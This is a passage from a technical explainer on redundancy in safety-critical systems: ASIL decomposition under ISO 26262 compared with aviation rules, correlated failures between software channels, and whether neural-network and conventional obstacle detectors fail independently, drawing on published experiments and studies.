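| Both computers run the same program | Both reject the same valid steering angle | Common cause | Develop different programs, or keep the program at D |
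| Channel 1 floods a shared data link | Channel 2 receives the driver's commands too late | Cascading | Separate the links |
| Water enters a housing that contains both computers | Both computers short-circuit | Common cause | Use separate, sealed housings |

The battery alone is enough to invalidate the split. Each channel can steer the car by itself, but one voltage drop removes power from both. Unless the manufacturer fixes this, both channels inherit ASIL D. Developing the computers to ASIL D would not remove their dependence on the one battery, so the manufacturer would still need a second supply to meet the safety goal. ISO's steer-by-wire standard calls for redundant control and power supply channels to stay active after a fault.

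Full independence between the channels would not be enough to justify the proposed B(D) + B(D), because ISO also assigns ASIL D to self-steering, in which the wheels turn without the driver's command. The car loses steering only if both channels fail, but one faulty channel might be enough to turn the wheels the wrong way. The channels are therefore not redundant against self-steering, and each inherits ASIL D unless something else can detect and isolate a faulty channel.

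Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, found the same asymmetry in the hybrid brakes. A wheel loses its braking only if both the friction brake and the motor fail, but it brakes too hard or too gently if either one delivers the wrong force. They rated the second hazard only ASIL A, for illustration, so it had little effect on the final levels, but the rating could be much higher in a real car.

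### Misuses and disputes

Azevedo and colleagues state that ISO 26262 "defines a simple integer algebra". They number the levels from QM = 0 to D = 4 and require the numbers in each combination of failures to add up to at least the hazard's number. Two ASIL B elements give 2 + 2 = 4, which is enough for ASIL D. Software can therefore search for cheap assignments. Their model of the brakes on a single wheel had 125 possible assignments, too many to compare comfortably by hand.

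The arithmetic gives the same splits as ISO's table, but it leaves out the conditions. Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be independent, which a shared battery could prevent.

In *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped develop ISO 26262, criticised industry's use of "modified" ASIL algebra because some applications did not fully follow the standard's intent. They offered two explanations: carmakers have to divide a system into parts and write requirements for different suppliers, and designers often build systems from components that already have their own ASIL.

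Ward and Crozier object to the same habit, which they call a "building block" approach. They often heard engineers ask how to decompose an ASIL D goal into ASIL B elements before anyone had considered whether the architecture was suitable. Sakurai (2020) reports in *「ASIL」分解の誤解* that the question is typical in Japan too.

Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge the dispute, citing D'Ambrosio and Debouk, but reply that their tool does not prescribe an interpretation and that designers must still consider how hard it is to prove independence. This is a fair defence of a tool that only suggests options. Parker and colleagues later wrote that combinations of two or more failures in their model "show the subsystem independence" needed for decomposition. This claim is too strong because a fault tree contains only the dependencies that engineers have entered. For example, two computers running the same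 faulty program appear as two separate failures until someone adds the program as a shared cause.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO 26262 has no explicit mapping between ASILs and failure probabilities, and suggests that a revised or new standard could supply one. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* had earlier criticized several standards for presenting architectural credit "without any justification". The equation B + B = D is a convention that engineers agreed on, not a measurement, and its usefulness depends on how well they enforce its conditions.

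Another mistake is to count identical copies of software as redundant. Favaro and Piovesan say that the independent elements in a decomposition are nearly always diverse, unlike the duplicated hardware that people usually mean by redundancy. They consider decomposition often harder and more expensive in software than in hardware, contrary to what many engineers expect, partly because it requires diverse programs.

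Some engineers mistakenly square an hourly failure rate to calculate the combined failure rate of two redundant elements. sakurai notes that the result has the unit "per hour squared", so it cannot be a failure rate. The correct expression also includes the length of time over which both elements can fail.

### How the rules differ from ARP4754A

| | ISO 26262 | ARP4754A |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A safety requirement | A failure condition and the combinations of errors that cause it |
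| Splits at the highest level | D + QM, C + A or B + B | A + C or B + B |
| Lowest level for a member at the highest severity | QM | C |
| Further splits | Engineers may apply the table again | Engineers must return to the row for the original failure condition |
| Independence not shown | Both requirements keep the original ASIL | Whatever the members share keeps the full level |

The highest level is D in ISO 26262 but A in aviation, so the letters obscure how much the rules differ. Splitting the highest level into B + B lowers both elements by two levels in a car but by only one in an aircraft. ISO 26262's C(D) + A(D) split has no aviation counterpart, because ARP4754A requires either one member at the full level or two members one level below it.

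Repeated splitting increases the difference between ISO 26262 and aviation. Ward and Crozier give an example in which engineers split a requirement twice to cover three redundant sensors. In principle, engineers could split an ASIL D requirement into two Bs and each B into two As, leaving four ASIL A elements to meet it. All four would have to be independent, and each would have to satisfy the requirement alone, which few designs could achieve. Aviation's table does not allow the equivalent outcome, however independent the members are.

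These comparisons show that ISO 26262 relies more heavily on the evidence for independence than aviation does, since it sets no minimum level that would still apply if that evidence turned out to be wrong. They don't prove that cars get less protection, because they count levels rather than hours of work, and nobody has shown that one automotive level is equivalent to one aviation level.

ISO 26262 sets no minimum level for the weaker element, which matters most when nobody knows how to assure that element. In aviation, developers who cannot meet the DO-178C objectives for level C with a neural network cannot use the options in the catastrophic row of the table, even if the network's partner is at level A.

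In a car, the same network could be rated QM(D). *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes decomposition as a way to handle elements that are too complex or too expensive to develop to a high ASIL, or that were not developed under ISO 26262. Azevedo and colleagues note that designers typically treat older components as QM.

If one element is rated QM(D), the other must be rated D(D). The D(D) element gets no reduction and must satisfy the whole original requirement by itself. The safety argument for systematic failures would be just as good if the QM element contributed nothing to safety. D(D) + QM(D) is therefore mainly a way to place the whole requirement on an element that engineers can assure.

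This is worthwhile when the safety requirement is much simpler than the function. A small chip can keep a motor off above a certain speed, regardless of why the main computer commands it to start. But if the requirement is to avoid hitting pedestrians, the conventional channel has to detect the pedestrians or keep the car from moving where any might be.

Switching the function off may not be enough either. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, ISO 26262 was designed mainly for functions that are safe when switched off. An automated car on a motorway has to keep steering and braking after a fault, so if a monitor disconnected the neural network, another system would have to drive.

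### Failures without a malfunction

Even a perfect decomposition addresses only some hazards. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. The first edition (ISO, 2011) named brake systems and adaptive cruise control as examples of systems whose performance it did not address.

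*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that a malfunction is a failure or behaviour that the designers did not intend. If a camera's memory chip corrupts an image and the car misses a pedestrian, the camera has malfunctioned. But even when the camera and computer work exactly as built, the neural network may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing because its training did not prepare it for that scene. This is just as dangerous, but nothing has malfunctioned, so engineers handle it under a separate discipline, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which has its own standard, ISO 21448.

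The gap affects claims of independence. Suppose a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, share the task of detecting obstacles. They use different physical effects and have separate computers, power supplies and software. A dependent failure analysis that covers only malfunctions might reveal no problem, yet thick fog can blind both sensors at once while each performs within its specification.

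Sari and Reuss offer several ways to extend dependent failure analysis to SOTIF-related technological shortcomings of this kind. They apply decomposition to the whole processing chain of an automated car, from cameras, radar and lidar to the algorithms that interpret the scene and decide what to do. Under the extended analysis, engineers in the fog example would have to treat fog as a possible common cause, even though neither sensor has failed in ISO 26262's sense. They could add a sensor that works in fog or prevent the car from driving itself in fog.

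*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues for assessing AI components under functional safety, SOTIF and AI standards together, whatever their classification. The argument is especially strong for QM(D) components, because the label indicates how much work ISO 26262 requires to guard against development mistakes, not how often a network misses pedestrians.

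These weaknesses are also harder to enter in a fault tree than a broken wire. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) models how incomplete specifications and the limits of sensors and AI lead to errors that vary in size and over time. A network may place a pedestrian half a metre too far away for one frame, or two metres too far away for a full second. The car can probably tolerate the brief error, but the longer one could make it brake too late. To decide whether a second channel would help, engineers need to know how large the errors are, how long they last and whether both channels make them at the same time.

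## How much risk does a second channel remove when failures are correlated?

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates nearly always overstates how much risk the second channel removes. Two teams can share no staff, tools or parts and still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everybody. The benefit of the second channel depends on how much the two channels' hard inputs overlap.

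### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Let a(x) be the probability that channel A fails on an input x, such as one set of radar readings, and let b(x) be the same probability for channel B. A finished program normally gives the same answer every time, so its failure probability on a particular input is 0 or 1. Before the program is written, a(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because it is the share of the programs the team might write that would fail on x.

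If the teams work separately, the probability that both channels fail on x is a(x) × b(x). To find the probability of a joint failure in service, average this product over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. With E standing for that average:

P(both fail) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E[a] and E[b] are the overall failure probabilities of the two channels, which ordinary testing estimates. Cov(a, b) is the covariance, the average over all inputs of (a − E[a]) × (b − E[b]), where a and b are the channels' failure probabilities on a given input. Multiplying out the brackets gives E[a × b] − E[a] × E[b], which is the equation above rearranged.

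The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. A failure of A is then evidence that the input was hard, so B is more likely to fail too.

The formula assumes that the channels fail independently on any given input. If a shared power supply failed, both channels could stop even on an easy input, so engineers have to add that risk separately.

### An example with easy and hard inputs

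Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and 1% are hard, for both channels alike.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Probability that A fails | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Probability that B fails | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Probability that both fail | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Each channel fails about 0.11% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about 1.2 times in a million. They actually fail together about 1 time in 10,000, some 83 times more often, and the covariance between their failures accounts for nearly all of that rate.

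When A fails, there is a 91% chance that the input was hard, so B also fails about 9% of the time, compared with 0.11% across all inputs. The second channel is still worth having because the pair fails 11 times less often than one channel would, but an engineer who multiplied the two channels' failure rates would have expected the pair to fail 910 times less often.

Better average performance may not reduce joint failures much either. If the developers made both channels a hundred times more reliable on easy inputs, each channel's overall failure rate would fall by about 9%, but the joint failure rate would hardly change. Halving both channels' failure rates on hard inputs would remove three quarters of the joint failures.

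### When the covariance could be negative

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs written to one specification by programmers drawn at random from one population. Their intensity function gives, for each input, the proportion of that population whose programs would fail. Since a and b are then the same function, their covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative. Joint failures are therefore at least as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two frequencies are equal only if every input that occurs in service is equally likely to make a program fail.

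The formula also covers majority votes. If 10% of programmers would mishandle an input, a majority of three programs fails on it only 2.8% of the time. If 60% would mishandle it, the majority fails 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single program.

In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. The functions a and b can then differ, which gives the general formula with the covariance. The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

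Suppose the hard 1% in the example were a different 1% for each channel. Each channel would still fail 0.11% of the time, but both would fail together only about 0.2 times in a million, a sixth of what independence predicts. Opposite weaknesses can remove at most the 1.2 joint failures in a million that independence predicts, while identical weaknesses can add almost 1,100.

Using two methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Because (a − b)² is never negative, a × b is never more than the average of a² and b². Two channels built with different methods therefore fail together no more often than the average for the two single-method pairs.

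Designers can try to build channels that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention nuclear protection systems whose channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. They add that the theory shows diversity to be worthwhile under plausible assumptions, but doesn't help calculate the benefit for a particular system.

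### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar data, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier project had exposed.

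Twenty-seven people, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a version of the program in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each was given a different set of tests, because a single set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

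Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 inputs with multiple failures if failures had been independent.

Knight and Leveson measured the excess of coincident failures with a z statistic, which is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation that independence implies. They obtained a value of 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

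Their tables also show how much pairs differed. Some pairs never failed on the same input, but version 20, written in California, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, written in Virginia, failed on. If the two versions had failed independently, they would have failed together less than once on average in the million tests. Using version 20 as a backup for version 8 would have gained nothing in those tests.

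The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line mistake to a poor understanding of geometry. They didn't think any of the common faults came from the specification. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson left open why so many were shared, but offered the greater difficulty of some parts of the problem as one hypothesis to explore.

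### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it tested a "casual programming process" rather than the disciplined method they recommended. They also considered the problem too small, the acceptance test too short and the communication between programmers too loosely controlled. In their own six-version study, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

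In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They allowed that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. The 200 tests were a condition for entering their own experiment, and the programmers had already done their own testing. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

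Their most important answer to the critics was that channels fail together when they are wrong on the same input, even if different faults cause the errors. Many coincident failures in the experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA group had reported how many faults matched but had not published failure rates or tested for independence.

A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran the test. *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. According to Knight and Leveson, the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

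The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. But all these experiments used students, so it remains open whether experienced professionals' errors would overlap less. Knight and Leveson suspected that they might overlap more, because students' errors could be more random.

Redundancy still helped even though failures were correlated. When Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took majority votes, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, roughly forty times lower.

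Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification. Of 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million trials, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

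Using different programming languages gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but that gain partly reflects one program that failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the failures in the first average. Voting masks the errors of such a program when the other two are correct, but not a mistake that most of the group shares.

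### A channel simple enough to be perfect

For two fallible channels, engineers need the covariance, which they seldom know. Littlewood and Rushby avoid it by estimating the probability that the second channel, B, contains any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure, rather than how often B fails.

The idea grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown channel had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The other channel was hard-wired and much simpler, and could also shut the reactor down on its own.

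Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. pA is the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and pB is the probability that channel B is imperfect. To give pB a meaning, they treat B as a random draw from all the programs its development process could have produced.

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
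2. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B and does not vary with the input. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

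Hard inputs no longer invalidate multiplying the two probabilities, because step 3 already assumes that B, if faulty, fails on exactly the inputs where A fails. If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

The result depends on several conditions. Either channel must be able to make the system safe by itself, and the two must share almost no mechanism. "Perfect" has to refer to the safety properties that matter, since a program can match a faulty specification exactly and still be dangerous. The estimate of pA must come from tests that represent real use and reliably detect wrong answers. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing practical down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

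B needs another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the program satisfies its safety properties. B also has to be very simple for such a claim to be credible. If testing reveals even one failure, B is imperfect and the developers have to replace it.

This arrangement resembles the level A monitor and level C function that ARP4754A permits. Littlewood and Rushby offer their analysis as formal support for such rules. In their version for monitors, the rate of undetected failures is at most the main channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from anything the two share. The analysis doesn't show that level A corresponds to any particular value of pB.

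A monitor can also raise false alarms, which the main channel cannot correct. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the bus, which blanked the electronic displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its program would not have revealed the problem.

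### Doubts that affect both channels

The bound pA × pB holds for known values of pA and pB, but a safety assessor has only beliefs about them. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less as well. The two beliefs are then correlated, and multiplying their averages gives too low a figure.

This effect is large with the numbers from the earlier example. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the requirements are right. If they are right, pA and pB are both 0.0001, and if they are wrong, both are 0.1. Each then averages 0.0011. Multiplying the averages gives 1.2 in a million, but averaging the product over the two possibilities gives about 100 in a million. The difference is again a covariance, this time over states of the assessor's knowledge.

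Littlewood and Rushby propose setting aside a probability C for problems common to both channels, and assuming that the system is certain to fail if such a problem exists. With PA and PB as the assessor's average estimates in the absence of common problems, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If further proof reduced PB to 10⁻⁴, the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵, because it cannot fall below C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends the same limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby accept that their result can be read as a warning against claims of extreme reliability. A minimum of 10⁻⁵ is clearly a problem for anyone who wants to claim a risk as low as aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures, although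 that limit is a rate per flight hour rather than a probability per demand.

*Conservative Reasoning About Epistemic Uncertainty for the Probability of Failure on Demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, addresses the same problem with an approach that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The assessor need not assume that the two beliefs are independent, but is left with up to 15% doubt that the 10⁻⁸ bound holds.

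### Why the standards look for causes

ARP4754A and ISO 26262 require engineers to argue that no shared cause can defeat both channels, through common mode analysis in aircraft and dependent failure analysis in cars. Measuring how often the channels fail together is impractical at the reliability that critical systems need. Showing with 95% confidence that joint failures happen less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours (340,000 years) of testing, even if none occurred. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at this level of reliability.

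A measured correlation would also be hard to apply to new conditions. The covariance depends on how often each input occurs, so if hard inputs rose from 1% to 2% in the example, joint failures would double without any change to either program. Debugging can also alter the covariance, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the possibility that testing makes each version more reliable but the versions less diverse. Engineers also have to assign assurance levels before they have two finished channels to measure. They can start looking for causes of joint failure from the design, and the search shows them what to change.

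But that search can miss the overlap that Knight and Leveson found. An analyst comparing versions 8 and 20 would have found that they shared a specification and programming language but had different authors, universities, compilers and computers. These facts would not have revealed that the two programs would fail on the same 323 inputs. The analysis also produces only a yes-or-no judgement of whether the channels are independent enough, with no estimate of how much risk remains.

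Tests reveal nothing about rare conditions that the testers left out, and they cannot detect a joint failure if they only check whether the two channels agree. Some advocates of dual programming proposed that check because it avoided the work of determining the right answers. Testing for joint failures against a separate reference is more useful for disproving independence than for establishing it. A million inputs were enough to disprove it for Knight and Leveson's programs, but a million results without a joint failure would have fallen far short of establishing it at the level required for a catastrophic failure condition.

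## Can a neural network and conventional logic be shown to fail independently?

Testing alone cannot realistically show that a neural network and conventional logic fail independently enough to meet the reliability that a catastrophic failure condition requires. Engineers can find and remove many shared causes of failure, and they have good reasons to expect the two channels to make different mistakes. But some scenes are hard for every method, and proving that the channels seldom fail together takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

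### What the two channels may share

Suppose a driverless train has a camera that films the track. A neural network and a conventional image-processing program each check the images for obstacles. The table lists six causes that could make both miss an obstacle and applies the definitions in ARP4754A and ISO 26262 to each cause.

| Shared cause | Example | Independence lost under ARP4754A | Treatment under ISO 26262 |
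|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Mud covers the one camera that both channels use | Item development: the camera is a common item and keeps the full level | Common cause |
| Definition of the operational design domain | Nobody listed snow-covered track among the operating conditions, so neither team prepared for it | Functional: one requirements error affects both | Common cause; ISO 21448 also applies if nothing malfunctions |
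| Training labels | The conventional program labelled the training images and missed grey rocks on grey gravel, so the network learned to ignore them | Item development, and functional too, because labels define what counts as an obstacle | Common cause |
| Pre-processing | One routine shrinks every image before either channel receives it, and a distant person almost disappears | Item development if the routine has a bug; functional if the specified image size is too small | Common cause |
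| Computing hardware | The network takes so much of a shared processor's memory that the conventional program answers too late | Item development, if the processor has a design error; engineers must also check that it keeps the functions apart | Cascading; a failure of the processor itself would be a common cause |
| Inputs that are hard for any method | Thick fog hides the obstacle | Functional, if both functions assume that obstacles are visible | Outside ISO 26262 if nothing malfunctions; ISO 21448 applies |

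Separate cameras, pre-processing routines and processors deal with three of these causes, but they add cost. The others are harder to remove because they come from what people decided to look for, or from the weather. The extended dependent failure analysis that Sari and Reuss propose would cover the fog.

A neural network learns from images labeled with the right answer. If a conventional program supplies the labels, the network also learns that program's mistakes. Developers have an incentive to use such a program because labeling by hand is slow. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate that a person needs 5 to 90 minutes to label one road image, at a cost of up to €22.50, whereas a conventional program can label thousands of images overnight.

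If the program also labelled the test images, the tests will count its mistakes as correct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. A language model used to mark other models' answers overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

### Reasons to expect different mistakes, and reasons not to

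A conventional program fails when its programmers chose a bad rule or implemented it wrongly, while a neural network fails mostly where its training examples were too few or unrepresentative. Different people can write the program and train the network, using different tools. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) therefore suggests combining different kinds of model for one task, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a rule-based system.

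*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a conventional program that has little in common with a neural network. The program compares each lidar point with the one below it. On flat ground, the line between neighbouring points is nearly level. Where the line suddenly tilts by more than 10 degrees, the program reports an obstacle. The paper lists a fatal crash in which a car's software disregarded a pedestrian because it had classified the pedestrian inconsistently and with low confidence. The lidar program cannot fail in that way because it never classifies objects.

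However, both channels have to work from the same scene. A grey rock on grey gravel offers little contrast to either an edge-detection rule or a network. The channels also have to meet the same requirement. "Detect obstacles" doesn't specify how small, distant or well hidden an object may be. If one team gets those details wrong for both channels, both will contain the same mistake.

Training data can make the two channels dependent in a way that no document records. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that developers use training data in place of a detailed specification. If the training images happen to include no fallen trees, the network is in effect required to ignore them. The conventional channel's programmers never see that requirement, but they may well tune and test their program on the same images, in which case it would pass every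 test even if it missed fallen trees.

The disagreement is about whether inputs are hard because of the method or because of the scene. Under Littlewood and Miller's covariance result, methods with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but both fail when a scene contains too little information. Only measurements can show which effect is larger for a particular pair of methods.

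### An obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, work through such a pairing for a freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h on ordinary railways with no staff on board and detects obstacles with cameras. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour on the rate at which the detector may report a clear track when there is an obstacle. This is the rate for SIL 3, the second-highest of the four railway safety grades. They consider it strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

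They concluded that a single channel based on machine learning could not meet this limit. Each of their detection modules therefore has two channels, with separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both channels report one but give different distances, the voter reports the shorter one. If the channels disagree for long, it reports a fault.

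The complete detector has three such modules. The train brakes unless all three report that the track is clear, so if the voters work, a collision requires all six channels to miss the obstacle.

#### Testing each channel

Gleirscher and colleagues wanted to find types of obstacle that a channel always misses. They first grouped the images that the network classifies as obstacles. Two images belong to the same group if one can be changed gradually into the other without changing the network's output. For the conventional program, images belong to the same group if the program follows the same path through its code when processing them.

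The next step uses a result from probability called the coupon collector's problem, which predicts how many packets of picture cards someone must buy to complete a set. Testers draw obstacle images at random until they have covered every group, and repeat this many times. They then suppose there is one more group, of obstacles that the channel misses, and calculate how many more draws would almost certainly produce an example. If none turns up in those draws, they can conclude with a chosen level of confidence that no missed group is as common as the one they supposed.

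#### Testing for independence

For the independence test, both channels process the same images. An algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer and records them as a grid. A χ² test, which checks whether two things coincide more often than they would by chance, then compares the grids. If it finds a dependence, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. Gleirscher and colleagues propose this test but report no result from it.

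The test may be a poor guide to joint failures. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their grids should match when both are right. Two channels can also miss the same obstacle for different reasons, just as Knight and Leveson's programs failed together because of different faults. Counting joint misses would be more direct. As with any such test, failing to find dependence would not prove that the channels are independent.

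#### The hazard rates

Gleirscher and colleagues modelled a module as a series of steps (sense, perceive, communicate, vote), each with its own chance of failure. They found that sensor and voter faults hardly affected the result. The probability that a module misses an obstacle is essentially the product of its two channels' miss rates. The table is based on their example, in which each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice every 24 hours.

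| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One module misses an obstacle | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Hazard rate with one module | 0.0016 × 2/24 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard rate with three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

(The study reports 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but the table shows the rate calculated from the study's inputs.) The rate for three modules is almost 300 times below the limit, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the detector is "already certifiable today". Certification would require a newer standard, ANSI/UL 4600, because the railway standard EN 50129 gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults.

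The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- All six channels fail independently. The three modules use differently trained networks and different conventional software, but the proposed test compares only the two channels within a module.
- Each channel misses no more than 4% of obstacles. The reports that Gleirscher and colleagues consulted suggested that neither kind of channel could get below 2% at the time.
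- The sensors recognise bad weather. Fog should produce a run of identical images without shapes, and snow or a sandstorm should look like white noise. At least one channel then reports a fault and the train stops.
- The developers build the rest of the system to SIL 4, the highest grade, so that no other design errors remain.
- The testers have a large database of obstacles on railway tracks from which to draw at random. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, describe such images as hard to obtain, and tested their own detector on railway images with artificially added obstacles.

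The weather assumption covers only fog thick enough to hide every shape. Thinner fog could hide a distant person while leaving the rails and signals visible, and nothing would prompt either channel to report a fault. The claim that the detector is certifiable today is therefore too strong. The arithmetic is correct, but it multiplies six miss rates whose independence the study did not test.

### How often learned models fail together

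Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and everyday images. They measured the correlation between the two networks' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same images. When the networks had the same training images, structure and method of setting the initial weights, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for everyday images. When all three differed, it fell only to 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all of that drop came from using separate training images.

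Strongly penalising the networks during training for making the same mistakes brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving the networks different views of the input helped more. Five networks that each received a handwritten digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. These were small networks on simple tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to a train or a car.

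*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested object detectors closer to those in real vehicles on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. One detector was wrong on 19% of objects in an average image, counting both missed objects and false detections. Five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4%, and no voting rule can correct those shared errors.

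Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors. Pairs from the same design family were both wrong on about 15% of objects, while the best pair, whose designs differ, were both wrong on 7.1%. That is still more than independence would produce. In the best pair, at least one detector was wrong on 32.2% of objects, so the two error rates add up to 39.3%. Two independent detectors with that total would both be wrong on at most 3.9% of objects. The excess is even larger for the other pairs.

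Language models provide evidence on a larger scale, although answering questions is very different from detecting obstacles. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. If the same applies to obstacle detectors, making two networks more accurate could make their failures less independent.

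Three studies from 2026 found similar overlaps.

| Study | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions | Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasts by three models | Average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |
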